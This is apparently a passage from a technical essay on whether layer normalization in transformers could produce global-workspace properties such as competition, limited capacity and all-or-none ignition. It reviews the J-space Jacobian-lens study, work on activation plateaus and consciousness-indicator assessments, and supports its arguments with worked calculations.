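| Exclusion of losers | Yes | No, every feature shrinks by the same factor | Weights can come close to zero, but only in that head | No, the program's draw excludes the other tokens |
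| Amplification of the winner through feedback | Yes | No, the strongest feature shrinks too | No | No |
| Availability to many processes | Yes, through long-range connections | To the layer that reads the normalized copy | To all later layers at that position, through the stream | Only the drawn token, through its embedding |

GPT-2 Small has 12 blocks, with two normalizations in each and one more before the unembedding. That makes 25 divisors per token position, or 25,000 for a text of 1,000 tokens. Each divisor depends directly only on the activations at its own position, so a strong feature at one position can affect the divisor at another only if an attention layer first carries information between them.

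A defender of the comparison could treat a token position as a moment in time. Contents in the brain also compete only with what is active at the same moment, and the transformer's attention brings relevant earlier content into the current stream before normalization divides it. On this reading, layer normalization is roughly as global as a workspace needs, because its pool contains everything that has arrived in the stream so far. The layers would then correspond to successive steps in the competition.

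This is a fair reply about reach, but positions differ from moments in an important way. The second target in an attentional blink is gone by the time the workspace is free again, whereas a transformer's stream vectors at earlier positions stay available to attention, so content that loses at one position can return at the next. The model also processes all positions in a prompt in parallel, and two positions can hold different contents without either suppressing the other.

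Attention's softmax does operate across positions, and a head can give a position almost no weight. However, GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, each with its own softmax. Suppose one head gives position A a weight of 0.9 and position B 0.1, while another gives A 0.1 and B 0.9. If the first head's weight on B drops to zero, the second head's weight on B is still 0.9. B is excluded only if every head that attends to it stops doing so, and no shared total ties one head's weights to another's.

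The output softmax has the widest pool of candidates, since it normalizes over every token in the vocabulary, but it runs after the layers and so cannot determine which contents they use at the current position.

### How the Jacobian lens finds the J-space

The strongest evidence for a limited store inside a language model is the J-space. The lens that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses to find it rests on the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that relates small changes in the stream at one layer to changes in the final stream. The study averages this matrix over positions and a thousand texts to get one matrix for each layer $\ell$:

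$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A content may have an unusual effect in one text, and averaging leaves its general tendency to make the model say a particular word, now or later. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives one direction in the stream for every token in the vocabulary. To read a stream vector $h$, the researchers compute

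$$\text{lens}(h)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

and list the highest-scoring tokens. The readout thus ends with a normalization and a softmax, like the model itself. Apart from any learned bias, neither changes the order of the tokens.

The vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions in the stream, so many combinations of these directions could produce the same vector. The study approximates the stream as closely as possible with a weighted sum of a small set of directions, using no negative weights. This sum is the stream's J-space component, and subtracting it from the stream leaves the part outside J-space.

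The J-space's directions therefore use the same coordinates as the rest of the model's content, whereas the original workspace theory predicted dedicated neurons. Dehaene and colleagues consider this a difference in implementation, and they note that recent recordings from the prefrontal cortex suggest that codes overlap there too. Because of this overlap, the J-space shares its normalization divisor with all the grammar and bookkeeping that the workspace is supposed to leave out.

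### How much the J-space holds

To measure capacity, the researchers added directions to the sum until another one improved the fit by less than a random direction would. Capacity was near zero in the first third of the layers and levelled off at a median of around 25 in the workspace layers, though it varies with the context.

Twenty-five directions don't necessarily represent 25 different ideas. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who wrote a separate part of the same commentary, point out that a vocabulary can contain "Dog", "DOG", " dog" and "chien" as different tokens with the same meaning. Counting tokens can also underestimate the number of ideas, because the lens has no single direction for a concept such as "sheepdog" if the vocabulary splits the word.

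In a second experiment, the model read a list of 80 words separated by commas, and the researchers applied the lens at each comma. They counted a list word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens in at least one workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any given comma, and the number stayed flat as the list went on. In any single layer, only one or two words were present.

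Lists of related words gave a very different result. After the single word "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "submarine". Within a few items, it contained nearly all 80 related words, including ones that hadn't yet appeared in the list. The study concludes that the model was representing the words' shared category through many of its members, rather than recalling dozens of entries.

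The researchers then changed the category partway through. When colours followed eight animals, one colour word was enough to make colours dominate the readout and largely displace the animals. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category appeared in the readout at the start of its block, stayed throughout, and disappeared within a few words of the next switch. Words persisted within a block long after the model had read them, so the displacement depends on a new category arriving, not just on more tokens passing.

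The model could also hold two concepts at the same position when told to think about both. It did worse on a multi-step arithmetic problem while holding another concept, a loss Dehaene and colleagues describe as moderate. They first noted that 25 concepts is well above the three or four slots usually estimated for human working memory. After seeing the list experiment, they accepted that the J-space holds only a small number of coherent ideas, but left open whether its limits resemble human ones.

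The experiment's way of counting words builds in competition, because whenever one token enters a layer's top 25, another has to leave. If one colour word activates its whole family, two dozen colours can push the animals down the ranking even if no animal has become weaker. The study reports that its main findings don't depend on where it sets the cutoff, and the limit of one or two unrelated words per layer is well below 25. But a fall in rank by itself doesn't show that anything inhibited the animals.

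### The most that normalization could contribute

Suppose that an experimenter removed the entire J-space component from the stream. If the J-space suppresses other content through the divisor, that content should become stronger. Write the stream as $x=c+r$, where $c$ is the J-space component and $r$ is the rest. Any positive multiple of $c$ also belongs to the J-space, so if $c$ is the closest point to $x$, the remainder must be perpendicular to it. Otherwise, stretching or shrinking $c$ would bring it closer. The squared lengths therefore add up:

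$$\lVert x\rVert^2=\lVert c\rVert^2+\lVert r\rVert^2.$$

If the J-space holds a share $s$ of the squared length, removing it increases the normalized strength of the rest by a factor of

$$\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-s}}.$$

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the study. If we treat variance as squared length, $s$ is at most 0.1 and the factor is at most 1.054, so removing everything in the J-space would strengthen the remaining content by at most about 5%.

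The increase could be larger, because the 10% is only the share beyond what a random set of directions of the same size explains. If the total share were 20%, the increase would be 12%. The increase could also be smaller, because variance leaves out whatever stays constant across texts, and some models have large, nearly constant outliers in their streams. If such a constant part made up half the squared length, a 10% share of the variance would be 5% of the squared length, and the increase would be only 2.6%.

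The same arithmetic applies to the switch from animals to colours. Suppose the animals account for 10 of 100 units of squared length, and the colours add another 10, perpendicular to everything already there. The squared length rises to 110, so the divisor grows by a factor of 1.049 and the animals keep 95% of their normalized strength. To halve the animals' normalized strength, the new content would need 300 units of squared length, 30 times as much as the animals had.

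Once the colours have replaced the animals, the squared length returns to 100. The divisor depends only on this total, so it is the same with colours in the J-space as it was with animals. Normalization therefore can't be what keeps the animals out after the switch. In the 2003 simulation, by contrast, the winner keeps suppressing its rival for as long as the winner stays active.

A small share of the stream can still have a large influence on the model's output. The researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a J-space component, which typically carried only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They swapped one concept for another in a task that asks the model to think of an item and name it. Swapping only the J-space components brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

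Much of this influence seems to come from the model's weights. In the workspace layers, the MLPs respond about ten times as strongly to J-space directions as to random ones. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that far more components read from and write to J-space patterns than ordinary ones, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network. This is evidence that J-space contents are widely available, as a workspace requires, but only weak evidence that the winning content is amplified. The weights are fixed after training, and the measured gain is a typical value for J-space directions as a group, so it gives no reason to think that a leading content increases its own lead.

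### Where the displacement comes from

If the divisor accounts for at most a few per cent of the displacement, some other process must cause nearly all of it. The list experiment narrows the possibilities, because the researchers always read the J-space at a comma. Every comma starts from the same embedding, so any information about animals or colours in its stream must have arrived through attention or been computed from information that did.

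The word "displacement" is therefore somewhat misleading, because it suggests that the animals were pushed out of a vector that used to hold them. The new comma after a colour word has its own stream, and if the animals are missing there, the model either did not bring them in or suppressed them after they arrived.

A single attention head could switch quickly from one category of words to another. Suppose a head attends to eight animal words and then to colour words as well, and gives each colour a score 3 higher than each animal. Each colour then gets about 20 times the weight of an animal. The animals' combined share of the attention falls from 1 to 0.28 after one colour, and to 0.12 after three. With equal scores, the animals would still have 0.89 after one colour. The softmax makes the change abrupt, but it favours colours only because they score higher, and the model's learned weights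 have to produce those higher scores.

Some direct evidence suggests that attention supplies the J-space. The researchers switched off "broadcast heads", the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that copy J-space directions most strongly and faithfully. In the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 lens tokens remained, compared with 86% when they switched off the same number of random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the control.

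In another test of the same intervention, the researchers inserted a concept into the stream during the user's message and asked the model what it had noticed. The model named the concept in 54% of cases normally and in 9% without the broadcast heads. These results show that J-space content depends on certain heads to travel between positions, but not that those heads determine which content enters J-space.

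The task also affects what enters the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage that called for an adjective next. When the researchers asked it to predict the next word, it produced an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear in the J-space. When they asked which part of speech would come next, the label appeared at three positions in the passage. Since the passage was identical both times, the difference must have come from the question through attention. A shared divisor couldn't have admitted the label in only one case, because it can't favour one feature over the rest.

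After attention has brought in the animal words, an MLP layer could still remove them by writing their negative. Suppressing each word separately would take too many neurons, but inhibition between four categories would take only 12. For example, a neuron that responds to colours could write the negative of a direction the animal words share. This would fit the finding that words appear and disappear by category. Such inhibition would be strong and selective, but its reach would be much narrower than layer normalization's. No one has yet looked for these neurons in the list experiment.

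The study doesn't establish what causes information to enter the workspace, but it suggests some analogue of attentional selection, because the same information can be inside or outside depending on the task. The calculation doesn't identify the mechanism either, but it makes direct suppression through the divisor unlikely. Normalization may still affect some borderline cases, because a change of a few per cent could push a unit across its threshold if it is already close.

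### Published assessments of transformers

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) turned several theories of consciousness into indicators that researchers can look for in AI systems. A 2026 journal article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, continues that approach. A slightly modified version of the 2023 list has four conditions for global workspace theory: specialized modules that work in parallel, a workspace whose limited capacity creates a bottleneck, broadcast to all the modules, and selection that depends on what the workspace already contains.

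Layer normalization hardly limits capacity in this sense. GPT-2 Small's residual stream is a vector of 768 numbers. Subtracting the mean removes one degree of freedom and fixing the length removes another, leaving 766. Every layer still receives all 768 numbers.

Although a fixed total strength limits how many messages a noisy channel can carry, much of the noise in a transformer's stream comes from overlapping features, and normalization divides this interference by the same factor as the signal. Overlap may well limit how many features a model can use at once, but it would do so with or without normalization.

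*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, a January 2026 preprint, breaks global workspace theory down into six markers. The selection marker requires a process that commits some candidates to a shared state and prevents the others from having comparable influence in that cycle. To meet the capacity marker, a system must admit only a fixed number of items at a time and prioritize when there are too many.

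The preprint rates the base GPT and Claude models "partial" on selection, with low confidence. It gives this rating because attention weights can favour some content, but their influence is distributed and soft, and no separate coordinator suppresses the rest. Both models get "weak" on capacity, with high confidence, because a transformer has no explicit rule limiting the number of items it admits. These ratings are based on the general design of transformers, since the companies don't publish the details of their models. When a GPT model is part of a system with tools, its selection rating stays "partial", but the confidence rises to high.

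The J-space results came out half a year later, and they would probably change these ratings less than one might expect. Under the preprint's criteria, exclusion isn't evidence of limited capacity if recency alone explains it. In the lists of unrelated words, only the most recent few words remained, so that result doesn't count. The lists with changing categories are better evidence, because old words stayed until a new category arrived. But the J-space has no known rule that enforces a limit, and such a rule is part of the preprint's test for capacity.

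In their part of the commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long assess the J-space against three claims of increasing strength. They find strong support for the weakest, that some of a model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, entering it and influencing the rest of the model through shared mechanisms. The strongest is that the stream also has the modules and global broadcast of workspace theory.

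They see signs of a unified stream but aren't convinced. The capacity results suggest a shared limit, although the lens may miss many of the concepts that are active. There is also some evidence that earlier contents shape later ones. When the model silently works out $(4+17)\times 2+7$, the lens shows 17, 21, 42 and 49 in turn. The broadcast heads could be a shared mechanism, but their scores are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space. One mark of a unified stream would be that contents compete for entry under the influence of everything already present, but they think a mechanistic account of entry is missing.

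Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, replicated the study's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, for the same collection. He is convinced that models have a space for intermediate results, which he compares to a working memory. He is less sure about the J-space's detailed properties, including its capacity and broadcast, and suspects that some may not carry over to other models. He takes no strong position on whether the J-space resembles a global workspace.

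In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) give one answer based on the architecture and another based on the J-space. In the architecture, they find no genuine competition in self-attention, because a transformer computes the relevance of all tokens in parallel in a single pass. No bottleneck forces a selection, and representations don't compete for a limited resource.

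They then qualify this in light of the J-space, whose significance they call "narrow but real". A network without recurrent loops can apparently still develop broadcast and competition under a capacity limit, with its layers serving as the time axis. They add that the evidence is good for a privileged set of representations but much weaker for a full workspace. This qualification is compatible with the 5% estimate because it concerns what a trained transformer can do, whether or not layer normalization is the source of the competition.

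## Do sharp all-or-none transitions inside models come from normalization?

Ignition is an abrupt jump, whereas RMSNorm responds smoothly to its input and weakens most content by only a few per cent. But a model normalizes dozens of times, so these small effects could in principle add up to a sharp switch. Researchers have found such switches inside language models, and the question is which operations produce them.

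### A mixture of two countries

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested for ignition by giving a model an ambiguous word. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the researchers filled the gap with a weighted mixture of two country names' embeddings,

$$e(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,e_B+\alpha\,e_A,$$

and increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At every layer, they recorded the residual stream $x$ at the mixed token and measured how far it had moved from the stream for pure B, $x_B$, towards the stream for pure A, $x_A$:

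$$\text{share}=\frac{(x-x_B)\cdot(x_A-x_B)}{\lVert x_A-x_B\rVert^2}.$$

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A at every layer, so only the path between them can differ.

In the early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about layer 38, a third of the way through the model, the share stayed near 0 as $\alpha$ increased and then jumped to near 1. The study's measure of sharpness is the transition width, the change in $\alpha$ that takes the share from 10% to 90%, which is 0.8 for a proportional response. The width fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42, so the sharpening began before the workspace layers.

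For each pair, the researchers then took the mixture that was most ambiguous on average and looked at the sentences one by one. In the early layers, most shares were near 0.5. About halfway through the model, the shares for the J-space part of the stream had split into two groups, near 0 and near 1, while many shares for the rest of the stream were still near 0.5. By the middle of the workspace layers, the shares for both parts had split, with a cleaner split in the J-space part.

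These two groups resemble the brain's responses at threshold but have a different source. When a person sees the same faint stimulus many times, noise can push the response on each trial into either group. A model's layers produce the same activations for the same input, apart from rounding, so the variation here comes from the sentences and country pairs. If one sentence switches to country A at $\alpha=0.45$ and another at $\alpha=0.55$, then at $\alpha=0.5$ a sharp response puts the first near 1 and the second near 0, whereas a gradual one leaves both near 0.5. The two groups therefore follow from a sharp response with varying thresholds and add little independent evidence of ignition. Each trial also starts afresh, so the experiment can't reveal hysteresis.

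At the same layer and position, the J-space part switched over a narrower range of $\alpha$ than the rest of the stream. Dividing the whole vector by one number scales both parts equally, so a shared divisor can't directly make the J-space part switch more abruptly.

### Plateaus and stable regions

Other researchers had already found similar switches in open models. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated GPT-2 Small's residual streams in random directions just before the second block and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. For streams from real text, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. For random vectors with the same mean and covariance, it began to change as soon as the rotation started.

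The rotation kept the vector's length constant, and the vectors already had a mean of zero, so the first LayerNorm divided by the same number at every angle. That division can't have produced the plateau, although the divisors in later layers may have changed. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of rotation and notes that models are more sensitive in some directions than in others. A divisor that depends only on length can't by itself explain that difference.

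In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) replaced the last token's residual stream after the first layer with points along a straight line from one text's stream to another's, and measured how far the final stream moved. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The gap between the logits of the two predicted next words, "quiet" and "a", followed a similar curve. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost in proportion to the distance along the line. They conclude that dissimilar texts lie in separate stable regions, while similar texts probably share one.

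They then repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token texts, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models. OLMo uses a LayerNorm without learned gains and biases, and Qwen2 uses RMSNorm, so the effect doesn't depend on subtracting the mean. The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. If the exception includes Gemma 2 and 3, which normalize each layer's output as well as its input, more normalization doesn't always make the jumps sharper.

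Normalization can't produce the jumps alone, and the clearest evidence comes from training. A randomly initialized model has all its normalizations in place, but its curves were close to straight lines. The jumps appeared and sharpened as training progressed, so they depend on learned weights.

Plateaus also depend on what the stream contains. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial streams from features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break each activation into a few features. These streams resembled real ones in several statistical properties but lacked the plateaus, although GPT-2 normalizes both the same way.

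### How steep a response can division produce?

Take two perpendicular embeddings of length 1. Their mixture has length

$$r=\sqrt{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2},$$

which falls from 1 at either end to 0.71 in the middle. If normalization restores the length to 1, the share changes from $\alpha$ to

$$\frac12+\frac{2\alpha-1}{2r}.$$

At the midpoint, $r$ is at its minimum, so a small change in $\alpha$ barely changes it, and the slope is $1/r=\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, compared with 1 without normalization. Normalization narrows the transition width only from 0.80 to 0.69.

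Normalizing a vector a second time changes nothing because it already has the right length. The second normalization also gives the same result if the layers in between only add multiples of the normalized vector to the stream, since this lengthens the stream without changing its direction. If division caused the switch, its whole effect on such a mixture would appear in the first layer, but the measured response sharpened over about twenty layers.

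The divisive normalization equation behaves differently when repeated. The table below compares it with RMSNorm, using an exponent of 2 and a negligible constant:

| $\alpha$ | RMSNorm, once | RMSNorm, four times | Normalization equation, once | Normalization equation, four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
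| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

At $\alpha=0.55$, the two inputs are in a ratio of 1.22 to 1. Each round of the normalization equation squares the ratio, so after four rounds it is about 25 to 1. The exponent produces this sharp transition. RMSNorm has no such exponent, so it leaves the ratio unchanged however many times a model applies it.

The figure of 1.41 depends on the angle between the two embeddings. If $c$ is the cosine of that angle, the slope at the midpoint is

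$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}}.$$

Two country names probably have fairly similar embeddings, and a cosine of 0.5 gives a slope of only 1.15. The slope is much steeper for nearly opposite vectors. It is 10 at a cosine of $-0.98$, and if the vectors are exactly opposite, the mixture shrinks to zero in the middle and normalization makes it jump from one vector to the other. So if the layers learned to represent two alternatives as near opposites, a single normalization step could complete the switch.

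An MLP layer can provide the missing exponent. SwiGLU layers, for example, can approximate squaring because they multiply two readings of the stream. Suppose each layer reads the normalized stream, squares the strengths of A and B, and adds the results to the stored stream. After $k$ such layers, the slope at the midpoint is $(k+2)/2$, which is 1.5 after one layer, 6 after ten and 11 after twenty. The sharpening in this example requires the divisor to change with the input. If each layer's divisor is fixed at its value for the pure inputs, the slope is still 1 after the first layer and 0.92 after the second.

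But MLP layers can produce a switch without a changing divisor. Let $d$ be the strength of A minus the strength of B. Suppose one unit outputs $\max(0, d+0.1)$, another outputs $\max(0, d-0.1)$, and the layer writes the first output minus the second to the stream. The result is 0 when $d$ is below $-0.1$ and 0.2 when $d$ is above 0.1. For the unnormalized mixture, the whole change happens between $\alpha=0.45$ and $\alpha=0.55$. The layer only has to write this result strongly enough to outweigh the mixture already in the stream.

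Division by itself is therefore too weak unless the alternatives nearly cancel, but the algebra can't show whether trained MLP layers rely on it.

### Freezing the layers of GPT-2 Large

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, studied this in GPT-2 Large using two texts that differed only in the last token. They gradually changed the stream at that token from one text's to the other's and measured the effect on later layers. The plateaus became flatter and the jump sharper with every layer between the change and the measurement. Earlier layers sharpened the response more than later ones. The squaring example has the same pattern, since its first layer multiplies the slope by 1.5 and its tenth by only 1.09.

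To find the source, they froze either all the attention layers or all the MLP layers. They did this by replacing each layer's output with its average over the whole path, so it no longer responded to the change. Freezing the attention layers had relatively little effect, but freezing the MLP layers eliminated the plateaus.

Attention was a plausible cause because its softmax can produce a sharp switch. If the mixture moves the difference between two attention scores from $-10$ to 10, the weight on one position is 0.12 at $\alpha=0.4$, 0.5 at the midpoint and 0.88 at $\alpha=0.6$. At the midpoint, this is five times as steep as a proportional response. The switch depends on both the exponential and the division by a shared total. In GPT-2 Large, however, the plateaus hardly depended on this switching in attention.

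Shinkle and Heimersheim then repeated the basic experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large from which Baroni and colleagues had removed LayerNorm. The curves were almost identical to the ordinary model's, but slightly less sharp. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest that removing LayerNorm disrupted the model and that the later training may not have fully restored it.

This is the most direct evidence that the switch doesn't need a changing divisor. The divisor may still contribute to the switch in ordinary models, because the MLP layers could have taken over its role during retraining. Shinkle and Heimersheim raise this possibility. They found that the stream vector gets shorter near the jump. A change of fixed size turns a short vector more than a long one, so LayerNorm is more sensitive there. Baroni and colleagues saw the largest increases in loss when they removed the normalizations before the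 MLP layers. This might be because these layers rely on the divisor most, or because those normalizations were removed first.

### Is the switch ignition?

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, first wrote that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They thought the Anthropic study had shown a limited capacity but not the nonlinear, competitive, all-or-none entry that the theory requires. While the study was still in progress, they proposed experiments to test for such entry, and the researchers added new analyses. In a later note, Dehaene and Naccache accept that the early layers represent an ambiguous input as ambiguous and that the J-space then moves quickly to one of the two possibilities, but they don't say that this settles the question.

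One proposed test was to vary the strength of a stimulus, such as the contrast of an image. As strength increases, the J-space should switch on at a threshold, while activity in earlier layers should rise steadily. The country experiment is similar, but it varies which of two contents enters the J-space, not whether any content enters. In the brain, a stimulus that is too weak causes a brief local response and never reaches the workspace. Mixing a country's embedding with an uninformative one, instead of with another country's, would be a closer match.

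After a few layers, the lens listed a country for unambiguous inputs but not for ambiguous ones. By layer 38, it listed one even for the most ambiguous mixtures. Weak evidence therefore seems to need more layers to enter the J-space, though in this experiment it eventually did.

Dehaene and Naccache also suggested presenting the same stimulus repeatedly at threshold and checking whether the outcomes fall into two groups. Researchers could do this in a model by adding a little random noise to the early layers on each run, so that the same sentence could produce either outcome.

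Competition is a separate requirement, and the evidence for it is mixed. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model copied a sentence while thinking about two things. When both were concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, they appeared at the same tokens about as often as chance predicts. At tokens where one appeared in the top ten of the readout, the other did too 46% of the time, compared with 53% in the control. When one was a concept and the other the answer to $3^2-2$, the figure was 9%, compared with 29% in the control. The computed answer also reached the top of the readout in fewer trials, 72% instead of 95%.

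A shared divisor explains this pattern poorly, because it responds to the total size of the stream and not to whether the content is a concept or a computation. The exclusion also differs from the one in the theory, since two unrelated concepts can occupy the J-space together. The study hasn't identified what causes a representation to enter, so it is still unclear how the sharp switch relates to this competition.

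The switch may also serve to correct errors. A model with more features than dimensions has to tolerate some interference, and Heimersheim and Mendel predicted plateaus on the theory that the network suppresses small errors before they build up. Such error correction makes the response flat around familiar contents and steep between them, but it doesn't require a limited store or competition for access. Heimersheim and Mendel warn that their results could have simpler explanations, including that GPT-2 behaves oddly on unfamiliar activations. Even so, their theory means that a sharp switch alone is weak evidence of a workspace.

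### Depth in place of recurrence

Dehaene and Naccache say that ignition in the brain occurs about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus, when recurrent connections let the activity amplify the circuits that first extracted the information. A standard transformer has no recurrent connections within a forward pass. According to recurrent processing theory, a rival account of consciousness, a single forward sweep is unconscious however far it travels.

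The reply is that a network with enough layers can do in sequence what a loop does over time. A recurrent network that runs for ten steps computes the same thing as ten layers with identical weights. The two-unit circuit described earlier, in which each unit inhibits the other with a strength of 1.5, gives an example. Let the stream store both inputs and both activities, and let each layer update the activities by

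$$x_i \leftarrow x_i+0.5\,\big(-x_i+\max(0,\;I_i-1.5\,x_j)\big).$$

An MLP layer can do this with weighted sums, a threshold and an addition to the stream. With inputs of 1.0 and 0.9, the activities develop as follows from rest:

| Layers | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

Ten layers are enough to nearly complete a winner-take-all competition without a loop or normalization. A transformer could therefore learn this form of competition, although nobody has shown that Claude does.

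Dehaene and Naccache accept that depth could mimic the time course of the human workspace. They note that the model also has a loop through the tokens it generates, but still count the absence of self-sustained activity as a key difference. The brain can keep a thought going for an indefinite number of cycles, whereas the competition in the example must finish by the last layer. A later layer also can't strengthen the earlier layers that first detected a content at the same position, and can only repeat their work with its own weights.

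### Looped transformers, Mamba and vision-language models

A looped transformer lacks the last of these limits because it applies the same layers several times before it produces a token. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, adapted the Jacobian lens to two such models. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 runs a core of 4 layers 16 times in their tests. Wang and Reid found a workspace in the repeated part of each model. They compared the two with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer whose 64 layers all have separate weights.

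The loops didn't produce the persistence that ignition has in the brain. Ouro rebuilt its workspace content in every pass. On a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, its second and third passes both represented "Italy", but a linear map from one pass to the next didn't preserve it. Later passes also tended to restore the original content after an edit, so the researchers had to repeat the edit in all the remaining passes. Huginn carried content through all 16 passes, but the researchers' interventions suggest that it kept recomputing the content from the input, which it receives again in each pass. In the 2003 simulation of the attentional blink, by contrast, the winning activity outlasts its stimulus.

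In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), Wang and Reid study Mamba models, which have no attention layers. Each block instead carries information about earlier text in a fixed-size recurrent state that it updates at every token. In all four models they tested, combining this state with the residual stream recovered known intermediate concepts better than the residual stream alone on at least five of six types of task. A workspace-like readout therefore doesn't require a softmax over earlier positions. The evidence that Mamba models use the content flexibly is weaker. When Wang and Reid edited a concept in a two-step question, the model often output the new concept itself instead of the answer that followed from it.

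Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, tracked a vision-language model as it learned to connect images with words. Concepts became readable early, but the model learned only later to bring up the concept a question called for. If normalization were enough for this selection, both changes should have appeared together. Huang and Wang's lens reads both the image encoder and the language layers, so it would suit Dehaene and Naccache's proposed experiment with images of varying contrast.

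None of these three studies isolates the effect of normalization, because all the models normalize their activations at least once before the output. The studies suggest that a workspace-like readout does not require attention or a particular kind of depth. They mainly examine which contents a model can access, so they provide less evidence on how sharply content becomes accessible.

### Repeating the mixture without a changing divisor

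The best test would combine the country experiment with models that differ only in normalization. Baroni and colleagues have released their GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, along with matching controls. Researchers could mix the same pairs of country names in all of these models and compare the transition width at every layer. If the changing divisor produces the switch, the width should stay close to 0.8 in the models without LayerNorm. If the MLP layers produce it, the widths should be similar with and without LayerNorm, as Shinkle and Heimersheim's results already suggest for GPT-2 Large.

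Unlike this experiment, theirs measured the distance from the two original outputs instead of the share, and it didn't separate the J-space from the rest of the stream. A full replication should also check whether GPT-2 has workspace-like layers, since the Anthropic study looked mainly at much larger models.

A simpler test avoids the problem of retraining by using an unmodified model. Researchers could interpolate every divisor linearly in $\alpha$ between its values for the two pure inputs, so that it no longer responds to the dip in length near the jump. If the switch stayed equally sharp, that response would be unnecessary for sharpness even in a model that had learned to use it. If the switch became gradual, ordinary models would depend on the response, and the retrained models would have learned a substitute for it.

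Models trained with Dynamic Tanh never have a shared divisor, so a sharp switch in a large one would show that training can produce the switch without layer normalization. However, tanh levels off at extreme values and could flatten the response on its own, so researchers would also need to check that most coordinates stay in its nearly linear middle range. A gradual response would be harder to interpret. It could mean that a model needs a shared divisor to learn the switch, even though GPT-2 Large keeps the switch when the divisor is removed afterwards.
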